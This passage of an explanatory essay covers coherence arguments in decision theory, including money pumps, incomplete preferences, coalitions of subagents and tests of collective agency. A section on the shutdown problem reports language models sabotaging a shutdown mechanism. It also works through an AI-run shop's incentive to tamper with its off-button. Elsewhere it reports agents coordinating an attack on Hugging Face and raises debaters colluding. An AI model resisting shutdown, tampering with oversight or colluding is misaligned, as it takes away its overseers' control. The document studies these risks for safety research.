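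He admits that all three are open to question. It is unclear, for example, why a subagent's promises should bind anyone. A later version of the agent may know much more than the earlier one that made the promise, and may have to give up a lot to keep it. Ngo suggests that agents might reason from symmetry: if I break my past self's commitments, my future self may break mine. This is a defence of McClennen's resolute choice, and it faces the same objection. My future self will decide after I have acted, so my keeping past commitments gives it no reason to keep mine, unless it takes my behaviour as a guide to its own.

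Ngo also follows the mathematician Scott Garrabrant in rejecting the independence axiom. Members who have agreed to be fair can have a reason to prefer a coin toss to either of its outcomes, as in the case of the hospital with one kidney.

In 2025 he described in more detail how a coalition might make decisions. Its members can't foresee every choice that they will face, so they bargain over a procedure and let it handle the cases as they come. He looked for procedures in which members do best by being honest. His simplest example was to let one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece. (Even this isn't perfect. A cutter who knows that the chooser cares only about chocolate can put slightly more than half the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other.)

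For larger agents he proposed a different procedure for each part of the work:

- Beliefs come from a prediction market, in which subagents trade shares that pay out if an event happens. The price serves as the coalition's probability.
- Actions come from an auction. Subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan, and the winner collects the reward that the plan earns.
- Values come from a vote. The coalition draws one ballot at random and follows it, so each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

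Ngo hypothesises that expected-utility maximisers who bargained over how to decide together would often settle on something like this. He calls the work vague and tentative and has no theorem to support the hypothesis. A commenter questioned his claim that a rational subagent would never bid more than it expects to earn, since a subagent might overbid once to mislead its rivals and profit later.

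A random ballot gives voters no reason to lie, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it decides the outcome. But all the voters may prefer another option to the draw. Suppose Dana, who loves the sea, and Emil, who loves the mountains, each now value the city break at 0.7 instead of 0.4. A random ballot sends them to the sea or the mountains with equal chances, which is worth 0.5 to each, so both would rather go to the city. They could agree on the city before the draw, but each would first have to judge whether the other was telling the truth about the 0.7.

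## Must an agent be able to rank every pair of options? (2022–2025)

A unanimity committee leaves some pairs of options unranked, and no seller can money-pump it. If a single agent can safely do the same, the coherence argument has a gap, because an agent that can't rank every pair of options isn't an expected-utility maximiser.

Suppose the job-seeker who can't rank a job in Lisbon against one in Oslo holds the Lisbon offer. A recruiter proposes to swap it for the Oslo job, and she may agree because she has no preference either way. The recruiter then offers her the Lisbon job back at $10 a year less. That difference is too small to settle the choice between the cities, so she may agree again. She then has the offer she started with, but at a lower salary.

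The job-seeker prefers the Lisbon job (A) to the same job at the lower salary (A−), and she does not rank the Oslo job (B) against either. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997. Unlike in the pumps for circular preferences, the job-seeker could refuse either swap without acting against any of her preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls such a pump "non-forcing" and admits that it is a poor scheme for an exploiter, who may end up merely trading one job for the other.

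### The mistake and the longer pump

If she makes both swaps, she has paid for something she could have kept for free. Gustafsson thinks the first swap must be the mistake, because by the second, A is no longer available and A− is no worse than B. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent goes on to do, so taking B was a mistake even if she would have stopped there. His rule of precaution is that an agent shouldn't give up an option for a path that may lead to something worse and can't lead to anything better.

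The rule protects the job-seeker from the recruiter's two swaps, but Gustafsson uses it to build a money pump that does compel her. She again starts with A, and this time she gets up to four offers. Accepting any of them ends the trading, and if she refuses all four, she keeps A without paying. The table lists the last offer first because she reasons backwards.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she does |
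|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B, less $1 | A | Either |
| 3 | B | A, or B less $1 | Accepts |
| 2 | A, less $2 | B | Either |
| 1 | A, less $1 | B, or A less $2 | Accepts |

At offer 3, she takes B, because refusing might leave her with B minus $1 and couldn't get her anything she prefers to B. At offer 1, she pays the dollar, because refusing might leave her with A minus $2 and couldn't get her anything she prefers to A minus $1.

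The argument shares most of its premises with the one against cycles, including decision-tree separability, the principle that only what the agent can still reach matters. It also needs some new ones:

- If the agent can't rank two options, a small enough loss on either side leaves them unranked.
- Ending up with A− after passing up A, as in the two-swap pump, is irrational.
- If a series of choices is irrational but the agent's preferences aren't, at least one of the choices is irrational.
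- What the agent will actually do later makes no difference to whether a choice is rational now.

Gustafsson argues that completeness requires only that an agent have a method for ranking two options when it compares them. A calculator likewise has a method for adding two numbers and doesn't store the sum of every pair. The argument is a reply to the objection that nobody could have an opinion about every possible pair of options.

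### What the theorems say

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a different objection to the argument in *There are no coherence theorems*. He reviewed the theorems AI researchers had cited and found that none of them shows an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser.

| Result | Does it mention losses? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
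| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | No | Why an agent should satisfy the axioms |
| Cox's theorem | No | Everything about preferences |
| Dutch book arguments | Yes | Everything about preferences |
| Complete class theorem | Yes | Why preferences should be complete and transitive |

The complete class theorem comes closest. Suppose someone going for a walk doesn't know whether it will rain. Taking an umbrella scores 3 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry, taking nothing scores 0 and 4, and taking a tent scores 2 and 1. The umbrella beats the tent in both kinds of weather, so the tent is dominated. The umbrella has the highest expected score if the chance of rain is at least 40%, and taking nothing has the highest if it is at most 40%. The tent isn't best at any chance of rain. In general, according to the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility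 for some assignment of positive probabilities to the circumstances. But the theorem assumes numerical scores. An agent that can't rank some of the results has no single set of scores, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Thornley traces the mistake to Omohundro's 2007 paper, which in his view overlooked completeness and continuity and confused acyclicity with transitivity. Gustafsson's money pumps for full transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences, so much of his argument depends on his pump for completeness.

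### Never take less than you turned down

Thornley answers that pump with a rule against choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Suppose the job-seeker follows this rule when the recruiter makes his two offers. If she keeps A, the trading ends. If she takes B, she has turned down A, so she refuses A−, which is worse than A, and keeps B. Either way, she doesn't end up with A−.

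The rule also protects her from the pump with four offers. At offer 4 she has already turned down B, so she won't take B less $1 and keeps A. At offer 3 she may therefore end up with either B or A. At offer 2 she refuses to pay $2, because she has already refused to pay $1 for the same thing. Refusing offer 1 therefore leads to A or B at no charge. A is better than A less $1, and B is no worse than A less $1, so she refuses offer 1 and pays nothing.

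An agent with circular preferences must act against a preference to follow such a rule. The job-seeker doesn't have to, since she doesn't prefer A− to B. She needs only the milder kind of resolute choice.

Thornley proves that this holds in general if the agent knows its future offers, reasons backwards and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule could make it act against a preference only by forbidding B, because B is worse than A, and leaving it with C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C would then be worse than A too, so an agent that looked ahead would never have turned A down.

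Gustafsson replied that the agent still has no reason to rule out A− at the second offer, because A is no longer available by then. He regards his defence of separability as the part of his book that excludes Thornley's rule.

He may be right about what rationality permits. But the job-seeker has no reason to accept A− either. If an agent happens to follow the rule, or its designers build it in, nobody can take its money, and it never has to act against its preferences. This undermines the prediction that capable agents will have complete preferences because they avoid sure losses.

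### Is the rule a ranking in disguise?

One critic proposed a money pump to supply what the complete class theorem was missing. Whenever an agent couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete the pump, since an agent with no preference wouldn't object. Thornley answered that an agent with the rule would object to exactly the swaps that complete the pump. The critic also suggested that agents without preferences escape money pumps only as a rock does. Thornley replied that a rock can be described as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. His agent can have any number of preferences and pursue them as powerfully as we like, provided that there is at least one pair of options it can't compare.

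Other critics disputed Thornley's use of "coherence theorem", and one proved a small theorem of his own. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, positive if it would pay to move and negative if it would have to be paid. If no round trip costs it money overall, and it would pay to move from x to y and from y to z, then it would have to be paid to move from z to x. Otherwise the three moves would form a money pump. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that it rules out only cyclic preferences, and that an agent with a price for every move already has complete preferences. The critic granted that no theorem meets Thornley's definition, but he found the definition odd and thought a plain-English summary needn't list every assumption. They agreed on nearly everything else, but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made an error.

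A more interesting objection is that the rule gradually completes the agent's preferences. Once the job-seeker has turned down A for B, she will refuse A−, as if she preferred B to A−. After she has seen enough offers, an observer may be unable to tell her from someone with a complete ranking.

But some observations would distinguish indifference from a gap. Suppose she has swapped A for B and the recruiter now offers her A+, the Lisbon job with $10 a year added. She would certainly accept if she had swapped because she was indifferent, but with a gap she may accept or refuse. If we let her choose afresh from A, A+ and B, she would always pick A+ if she were indifferent between A and B. With a gap, she never picks A but may pick A+ on one occasion and B on another.

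Thornley concedes that people who build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding it precisely, could well get something close to an expected-utility maximiser. But he denies that money pumps would lead an agent that started with gaps in its preferences to fill them.

### Several utility functions at once

Another participant in the discussion conjectured that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences acts as if it had picked a utility function at random at the start and then followed it. Thornley thought this roughly matched a known result.

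The mathematics goes back to Robert Aumann, who in 1962 dropped completeness from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. He showed that, under suitable conditions, there is still a utility function that gives the higher expected utility to whichever of two lotteries the agent prefers. But this function ranks every pair, including those that the agent doesn't, so it doesn't show where the gaps are. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem by using a set of functions. If preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, there is a set U of utility functions such that

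X is at least as good as Y exactly when EUᵤ(X) ≥ EUᵤ(Y) for every u in U

where EUᵤ is expected utility calculated with u. The agent has a gap wherever two functions in the set disagree. If the set contains a single function, we are back with von Neumann and Morgenstern.

Suppose two functions describe the job-seeker, who now also has an offer from Porto.

| Option | First function | Second function |
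|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 10 | 5 |
| Oslo | 5 | 10 |
| Porto | 6 | 6 |
| Coin toss: Lisbon or Oslo | 7.5 | 7.5 |

She can't rank any two of the three jobs. But both functions put the coin toss above Porto, so she prefers the toss to Porto, even though she doesn't prefer either of its possible results to Porto. Her preferences work like those of a unanimity committee that votes on lotteries as well as on guaranteed outcomes.

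*The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) allows for gaps in beliefs as well. It drops completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice when the probabilities aren't given. The resulting preferences correspond to a set of expected utilities in which an outcome's value may depend on the circumstances. At least one member of the set must separate into a probability function and a utility function that doesn't depend on the circumstances.

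### How much the agent has to foresee

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* formalizes the rule that Thornley stated informally and proves more about it. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it to. An invulnerable agent is both. This is the more demanding standard that Soares had in mind for markets. The two-swap pump tests it, because the job-seeker's preferences permit the loss but don't compel it.

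Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. At each point the agent discards any available plan that is worse than another, along with any plan it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. It may then pick any remaining plan that wasn't worse than another plan at an earlier point. When the recruiter offers A−, for instance, the plan of accepting it is no worse than keeping B. But at the start that plan was worse than keeping A, so the job-seeker can't pick it now.

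Petersen requires only that no cycle of "at least as good as" in the agent's preferences contains a strict preference, which is weaker than full transitivity. A diner who prefers soup to salad and salad to pasta meets this condition if they can't compare soup and pasta, but not if they are indifferent between them.

What the rule achieves depends on how the agent thinks about the future:

- An agent that takes each offer as it comes is unexploitable, at least where no chance is involved. It may still wander into a loss that nothing compels.
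- An agent that picks its favourite plan and reconsiders at every step is invulnerable, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. (Someone who predicts the agent's choices and acts on the predictions would break this condition.)
- An agent that reasons backwards is invulnerable without that restriction. Where options are tied or unranked, it works out what would follow from each and then compares the results.
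- A fully resolute agent is invulnerable almost by definition, since it carries out the best plan it saw at the start.

Real systems rarely know every offer that is coming, and Thornley has become less sure that predictions about advanced AI should assume such foresight. Suppose a diner prefers A to B and B to C but can't rank A against C. If the diner picks C over A without knowing what will follow, a seller can charge a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. The diner has then paid two pennies for A after turning down the chance to have it for free. With foresight, the diner would have taken A at the start. Thornley accepts that this may be a reason to expect advanced systems to have transitive preferences, though not complete ones.

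Petersen examined agents that don't suspect more offers may come. Suppose the job-seeker takes B, believing her choice is final, and the recruiter then offers her A−. To avoid ending up with a worse job than one she turned down, she has to keep B, although she can't rank it against A−. Petersen calls it "trammelling" when repeated choices narrow an agent's options in this way, and he proved a limit on it. If options fall into classes, such as jobs in Lisbon and jobs in Oslo, and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none from different classes, then it can always choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes. In this example, those options are the best job in each city, so surprise offers never force the job-seeker to always pick Lisbon, however many she gets. The proof doesn't cover chance events, which Petersen left for later work.

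### A plan in place of a contract

These results seem to contradict Wentworth and Lorell, who claim in *Why Not Subagents?* that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy, but their claim is about a committee whose members judge each swap by itself. If the committee holds A and can swap A for B and then B for A+, it keeps A, although every member prefers A+.

A single agent that follows Petersen's rule sees that it can get A+, so it rules out keeping A. It swaps A for B, and then either takes A+ or keeps B. Unlike John and David, it needs no contract to do this, because it has no preference for keeping B.

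Uncertainty doesn't necessarily change this. Suppose the job-seeker knows there is only a 10% chance that she could later exchange the Oslo job for A+, the better-paid job in Lisbon. If she can't rank Lisbon against Oslo, she probably can't rank Lisbon against Oslo with that chance added, so keeping the Lisbon job (A) is not a dominated strategy. If she does prefer the gamble, she can take it.

Thornley's rule may need enforcement in a group. Suppose Ana and Ben share A. Ana ranks A above A− and A− above B, while Ben ranks B first, then A, then A−. They make any swap that at least one of them wants. Ben wants to swap A for B, and Ana then wants to swap B for A−, so they end up with A−, which both like less than A. The rule would forbid the second swap, but Ana has a reason to break it because she prefers A− to B. The pair could agree to the rule in advance, but they would need some way to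 hold Ana to it.

Wentworth suspects that a group and a single agent differ less than this. He conjectured that wherever committee members would trade concessions and so act more like a single maximiser, one agent with the same gaps in its preferences would commit itself to the same behaviour. He hadn't worked through the mathematics. Petersen asked for a case in which the agent itself, rather than an imagined set of negotiators, strictly prefers making that commitment over following his rule. His theorems suggest there is none, because no other available plan would leave the agent predictably better off.

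Wentworth thinks this only means that the trammelling happens all at once, when the agent picks its plan, and that the agent then acts as though it had complete preferences. He has a point, because if the agent can randomise between plans and a few utility functions represent its preferences, then any plan that isn't dominated maximises some weighted sum of those functions. While the agent carries out the plan, an observer could take it for an expected-utility maximiser with those weights.

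Petersen answers that we should look at what the agent could have chosen. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it prefers hay, since it might go to the water if we put it back at the start. The two sides agree about what the agent does. They disagree about whether the freedom it had at the start is worth anything, which depends on why one wants an agent to have gaps in its preferences.

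### An agent that doesn't mind being switched off

Thornley wants agents to have incomplete preferences for the sake of safety. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) describe the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise do their work well. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks.

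Thornley had proved that the three requirements are hard to combine. An agent that cares whether the button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the pressing, and an agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often care. Benavoli and colleagues give up continuity in response. Their robot treats an instruction to shut down as infinitely more important than its task, so no gain from the task could justify ignoring it. Thornley gives up completeness instead. He proposes agents that have preferences between outcomes in which they shut down at the same time, but do not rank outcomes with different shutdown times against each other.

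Suppose an AI system runs an online shop and can pay $5 to make it less likely that its owner will shut it down at noon.

| Action | Earnings if shut down at noon | Earnings if it runs until evening | Chance of running until evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | $10 | $100 | 50% |
| Interfere with the button | $5 | $95 | 90% |

A system that maximises expected earnings interferes because doing so raises them from 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $100 = $55 to 0.1 × $5 + 0.9 × $95 = $86. Thornley's agent compares the two noon outcomes with each other and the two evening outcomes with each other. Interfering costs it $5 in both cases and otherwise only changes the chance of each, which it doesn't value. So it leaves the button alone, but it still has an incentive to sell as much as it can.

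Gaps in the agent's preferences aren't enough for this, so Thornley adds conditions on how it chooses between lotteries. These ensure that it doesn't mind probability shifting between different shutdown times. His 2025 version, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, is named after its central requirement, "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. With further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely the different lengths are. It acts much like an ordinary maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down.

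The design relies on interference losing the shop money. If the software that watches the button slows the shop down, and removing that software would bring in $2 more whether the system runs until noon or evening, the agent in the example would remove it. Its owner would need another way to prevent this.

The main objection is Wentworth's point about plans. If the agent defends whichever plan it picks, it matters little for safety that it could have picked a different one at the start. An agent that settles on a plan in which nobody presses the button might stop people from pressing it. Another critic gave an example with three options. Suppose the button is unpressed in A and A+ and pressed in B, and the agent can reach A+, which it prefers to A, only through B. The agent will discard the plan of keeping A and always get the button pressed first, so it has a reason to influence the button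 even though it can't rank A against B.

Petersen agrees that gaps and his own rule aren't enough to make an agent accept shutdown, and says that Thornley's further conditions are meant to prevent such behaviour. He hadn't yet worked out exactly how an agent that satisfied his rule and all of those conditions would behave. In the critic's example, if the agent's preferences are about whole trajectories, the route through B is part of the outcome, and the agent compares that trajectory only with others of the same length.

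Developers would also have to create the gaps. They commonly train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and Benavoli and colleagues point out that these people usually can't say that two answers are incomparable. Someone forced to pick may pick differently the next time, and the system will then treat the gap as an error in that person's judgement.

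## When a group of AI systems acts as one agent (2023–2026)

Suppose a city hires an AI company to design a bridge. One program proposes designs, a second looks for weaknesses in them, and a third estimates their cost. Each program may be extremely capable, but it isn't obvious that the three together have any preferences.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services like these. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that a system made up of rational agents must itself be a single agent. A service can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms trivially, for example by acting only once, so that it can't show inconsistent preferences. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of several rational agents, and together they may reach a result that all of them like less than another. Some services also work against each other on purpose.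 The program that looks for weaknesses in the bridge is useful because it doesn't share the designer's aim, and the city can consult it without consulting the designer.

Wentworth and Lorell expect committee members to sign contracts that make them act more like one maximiser, but this requires that they can bargain. Drexler points out that a fixed function, such as a program that translates English into French, can't negotiate or adapt to another agent's purpose. This limit doesn't apply to agents that exchange messages and revise their plans. Drexler grants that people could combine services into a single agent, and that evolutionary pressures might produce unintended agent-like behaviour.

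In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest that human-level AI agents could form "Group Agents", such as fully automated corporations, with aims that differ from those of their members. Developers might set up such groups deliberately, or the groups might grow out of a market for AI services. The members could be copies of one base agent and could communicate far faster than people. An AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management. The argument is mainly about what such groups could achieve, and it doesn't establish that their preferences would be coherent.

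In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined in one attack on the company Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, which summarises METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The attack is evidence of large-scale coordination, but it doesn't show whether the agents had a common preference. To find that out, we would have to know how the group's choices change when its circumstances change.

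### One agent or two?

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn this idea into a test. A group counts as one agent if a simpler model, in which a single agent pursues a single goal, correctly predicts how the group responds to interventions. The test ignores what the members think or intend, and works like this:

1. Describe the members in detail, including how each would change its policy if something else changed.
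2. Write a simpler model in which one agent with one utility function takes their place.
3. Specify how the members' actions translate into the single agent's actions, and how changes in the detailed model translate into changes in the simpler one.
4. Make a change in the detailed model, let the members adjust, and translate the result. Then translate the change first and let the single agent adjust. The two results must agree for every change that the translation covers.

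Suppose a program chooses between two layouts for a shop's website. One part, the critic, predicts what share of visitors will buy under each layout. The other part, the actor, shows whichever layout has the higher prediction. The critic aims only at accuracy, and the actor only at a high prediction, so neither aims at sales. If 5% of visitors buy under the first layout and 3% under the second, the program shows the first. If tastes change and 6% now buy under the second, the critic revises its prediction and the actor switches. The program makes the same choices as a single agent that wanted sales would.

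Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the one-agent model is exact for a simple system of this kind if the critic predicts perfectly. This matters for safety because we would miss an incentive if we examined only the parts. Under a standard analysis of incentives, neither part has a reason to influence the visitors, but an agent that wants sales does.

A group can share a goal and still fail the test. Suppose two delivery robots can each use an old or a new radio channel. Each gets 1 if both use the old channel, 2 if both use the new one, and 0 if they use different channels. A single agent in charge of both robots would always choose the new channel. But if both robots are on the old channel, neither gains by switching alone, so they may stay there, which the one-agent model doesn't predict. If each robot instead assumes the other will adapt to its choice, both choose the new channel and the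 pair passes. Easwaran and Stern's condition for holding a group to a standard of coherence has the same two parts: its members share a value and can coordinate.

The test also has to rule out groups that pass trivially. Any behaviour is compatible with indifference between all outcomes, as with Shah's twitching robot. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy changes in at least some circumstances. They prove that if no member of a group ever changes its policy in response to anything else, the group isn't a non-trivial agent, provided the simpler model keeps all the information the group acts on. This supports Drexler's claim about fixed functions.

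They hope results like this could help with AI debate, a safety method in which two systems argue against each other and a judge decides. The method could fail if the debaters were in effect one agent with a goal of its own. But debaters that adapt to each other don't meet the proof's condition, so ruling out collusion between them would require a stronger result.

### Five countries and a thousand citizens

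Jørgensen and colleagues also tried a looser version of the test in a simulation. There are 1,000 citizens in five countries, and each country votes on how much to pollute. If a country pollutes by q and the whole world by Q, a citizen's utility is

a × q − b × q² − d × Q²

The first two terms are the citizen's benefit from the country's own pollution, which is good up to a point. The last term is the harm from the world's pollution. The values of a, b and d vary by citizen. The intervention is a tax or a campaign that lowers a by different amounts for different people. The countries then vote again until the pollution levels settle.

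In the simpler model, each country is one agent with a utility function of the same form, A × q − B × q² − D × Q². Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes to the citizens to learn how to adjust the countries' goals. They then compared its errors on 500 new sets with the errors from predicting no change.

| Voting method | Reduction in error | Error if we predict no change | Error of the one-agent model |
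|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | 88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | −9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method, citizens report their utility functions, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. Payments between citizens remove the incentive to misreport that David had when he and John were choosing a pizza. The sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the form the simpler model assumes, so this country is a single agent by construction. The one-agent model would be perfect if the network had learned the right adjustments exactly.

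With median voting, the one-agent model isn't guaranteed to fit well, because a different citizen may be in the middle after each change, but the error still falls by 88.6%. With a random dictator, the simulation randomly picks one citizen from each country to decide, and the model does worse than predicting no change.

These figures measure predictability more than coherence. Each random dictator has a utility function, and a country that always obeyed the same dictator would be an ideal single agent. Most of the error seems to come from not knowing which dictator will be drawn, since even predicting no change gives an error of 4.645, compared with about 1.25 under the other two methods.

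The good result for median voting is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the simpler model, a country's best choice is

q = A/(2B) − (D/B) × Q

The network can assign each country a new value of A/B after every change, and some value of A/B will reproduce any pollution levels. For instance, if D/B is 0.4 and a country pollutes by 2 while the world pollutes by 10, then A/B = 2 × (2 + 0.4 × 10) = 12 reproduces those levels. So the low error shows that pollution depends on the citizens' preferences in a regular way that a network can learn. A stronger test would hold a country's goal fixed, change only the citizens of other countries, and check whether the country responds as the formula predicts. Jørgensen and colleagues use such changes to estimate D/B, but their table doesn't show separately how well the formula predicts these responses for median voting.

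The setting also favours majority rule, because voting cycles can't arise when countries with these utility functions vote on a single number. If the countries also voted on how to spend the money from a pollution tax, majority preferences could cycle, as they do for Ana, Ben and Cleo. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation only as a proof of concept.

### Members that look incoherent alone

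Ana, Ben and Cleo each have coherent preferences, but their committee does not. A group can also be coherent when its members are not, if they are copies of a program that share a budget.

Each copy controls an equal part of the purse and stakes a fraction f of it on its own fair coin. If it wins, it gets back three times its stake, and if it loses, it gets nothing. Its part of the purse is multiplied by 1 + 2f or by 1 − f. All the copies want to maximise the expected logarithm of the whole purse, so they value every doubling equally and would avoid any risk of losing everything. They can't talk to each other, so they all use the same f.

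A single copy maximises

½ ln(1 + 2f) + ½ ln(1 − f)

At the best f, a slightly larger stake gains as much as it loses, so 1/(1 + 2f) = 1/(2(1 − f)). This gives 2 − 2f = 1 + 2f, so f = 0.25.

With two copies, there is a 1/4 chance that both win, a 1/4 chance that both lose and a 1/2 chance that only one wins. If only one wins, the purse is multiplied by the average of 1 + 2f and 1 − f, which is 1 + f/2. The copies therefore maximise

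¼ ln(1 + 2f) + ½ ln(1 + f/2) + ¼ ln(1 − f)

Setting the slope to zero gives

2/(1 + 2f) + 2/(2 + f) = 1/(1 − f)

which simplifies to 8f² + 5f − 4 = 0. The positive solution is f = (√153 − 5)/16, or about 0.46.

The table adds the case of three copies. "Typical growth" is the steady growth rate that would give the same expected logarithm.

| Copies | Best stake | Typical growth per round | Growth if each stakes 25% |
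|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 46% | 11.9% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 63% | 17.5% | 10.3% |

As more copies join, the share of winners gets closer to one half. The purse then grows by a factor of about 1 + f/2, so the best stake approaches 100%, but stays below it because all the copies might lose at once. This requires the coins to be independent. If every copy bet on the same coin, the best stake would remain 25% however many copies there were. Copies of one AI model may well make the same mistakes, which would make their bets more like bets on one coin.

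Someone who watched only one of the two copies would see it stake 46% of its money. This would look reckless, because a copy betting that much on its own would have a typical growth of just 1.8%. The observer could explain the stake by describing the copy as an expected-utility maximiser with a taste for risk, but some of its other choices fit no utility function for its own money.

Suppose each of two copies has $1,000 and can exchange it for a gamble that pays $1 or $10,000 with equal probability. For each plan, the table gives the guaranteed amount in the purse that the copies would value as highly as the plan.

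| Plan | Equivalent sure amount |
|---|---|
| Both keep their money | $2,000 |
| Both gamble | $1,414 |
| Each tosses its own coin to decide whether to gamble | $2,362 |

If the copies have to follow the same rule, they prefer keeping the money to gambling. But they would rather each toss a coin to choose between the two than keep the money for certain. Together, these preferences violate the independence axiom. Tossing coins helps because half the time exactly one copy gambles, which is worth $3,318 to them. If they could talk, they would agree that only one of them should gamble. As in the puzzle of the hats, members who can't agree on who should act may do better by leaving it to chance.

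The purse itself is coherent, since every choice maximises the expected logarithm of its total. A seller also can't easily exploit the apparent mistake. Suppose that whenever a copy's toss comes out in favour of gambling, he offers to let that copy keep its $1,000 for a small fee. He expects it to accept because it turned down the gamble when he offered it outright. But both copies follow the same rule. If they accept, both always keep their money and sometimes pay the fee, which is worth a little less than $2,000. Refusing preserves the original plan, which is worth $2,362, so they refuse. They do have to stick to the rule after the toss, as a resolute agent would.

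To predict what these copies will choose, we have to know that they pool their money and how many of them there are. If we tested each copy separately on gambles without knowing this, we could judge it incoherent even though the group is coherent.

### Combining agents by pooling their probabilities

The copies in the betting example have the same aims, but Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when agents with different aims would all gain from becoming one. They model an agent as a set of probabilities for what it will do or bring about. This suits language models, which give every possible next word a probability and usually draw one at random according to those probabilities. An agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, so it most prefers the outcome it is most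 likely to bring about.

There are two common ways to combine such agents. A linear pool takes a weighted average of their probabilities. A logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities instead, each raised to the power of its agent's weight, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(o) = P₁(o)^w₁ × P₂(o)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^wₙ / Z

where the weights add up to 1 and Z does the rescaling. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The combined agent doesn't maximise this sum, though. It only chooses outcomes with a higher sum more often.

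An agent gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the pool's probabilities than under its own. Lee and colleagues prove three results about whether everyone can gain:

- With only two outcomes, two agents with different probabilities can't both gain from a logarithmic pool.
- With three or more outcomes, any number of agents can all gain from a logarithmic pool, if their probabilities are suitable.
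- With a linear pool, it is impossible for some agents to gain and none to lose, however many outcomes there are.

When there are only two outcomes, an agent is better off the more likely its favourite is. Pooling gives each outcome a probability between the two agents' own. It therefore leaves both agents worse off if they have different favourites. If they share a favourite, the agent that was more likely to choose it is worse off.

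A third outcome gives the agents something to agree on. Suppose two agents choose lunch together, and each would choose soup 70% of the time. The first would choose steak 29.9% of the time and tofu 0.1%, while the second would choose tofu 29.9% of the time and steak 0.1%.

| How they choose | Soup | Steak | Tofu | Expected utility of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent alone | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% | −0.62 |
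| Second agent alone | 70% | 0.1% | 29.9% | −0.62 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 95.3% | 2.35% | 2.35% | −0.53 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 70% | 15% | 15% | −1.47 |

In the logarithmic pool, each agent comes close to vetoing the dish it dislikes. This leaves soup, which both like best, so both gain. The pair resembles a unanimity committee, except that a low probability is only a partial veto. Both gain only if each agent very strongly dislikes the other's second choice. If each gave that dish a probability of 1% instead of 0.1%, and its own second choice 29%, both would lose from pooling.

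The linear pool is equivalent to letting one randomly chosen agent decide, so each agent now has a 15% chance of getting a dish it can hardly stand. Lee and colleagues compare it to a random dictatorship and consider such groups unstable. This counts somewhat against Ngo's own suggestion that a coalition could settle its values by drawing a ballot at random.

The gains from the logarithmic pool depend on the agents choosing at random, in proportion to their probabilities, instead of maximising their own utility, which is unusual. An agent that maximised its utility would choose soup every time and get −0.36, which is better than the random chooser does in the pool. Part of what the random chooser gains by joining comes from the pool choosing soup more consistently. The results therefore give an expected-utility maximiser no reason to join a group.

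Lee and colleagues also prove that if an agent of this kind gives every outcome a nonzero probability, we can write it as a logarithmic pool of as many different subagents as we like. As with Wentworth's committees, being able to describe an agent this way is no evidence that it really has parts. We can't work out from a language model's word probabilities alone how many subagents it contains, if any.

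## How coherent the preferences of language models are (2025–2026)

Researchers can test whether a single set of preferences explains a language model's answers to many related questions. Since 2025, several research groups have asked models thousands of such questions. Some looked for cycles, some checked whether answers changed when the same choice was presented in a different form, and some checked whether what a model says it prefers is related to what it does.

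### Turning answers into utilities

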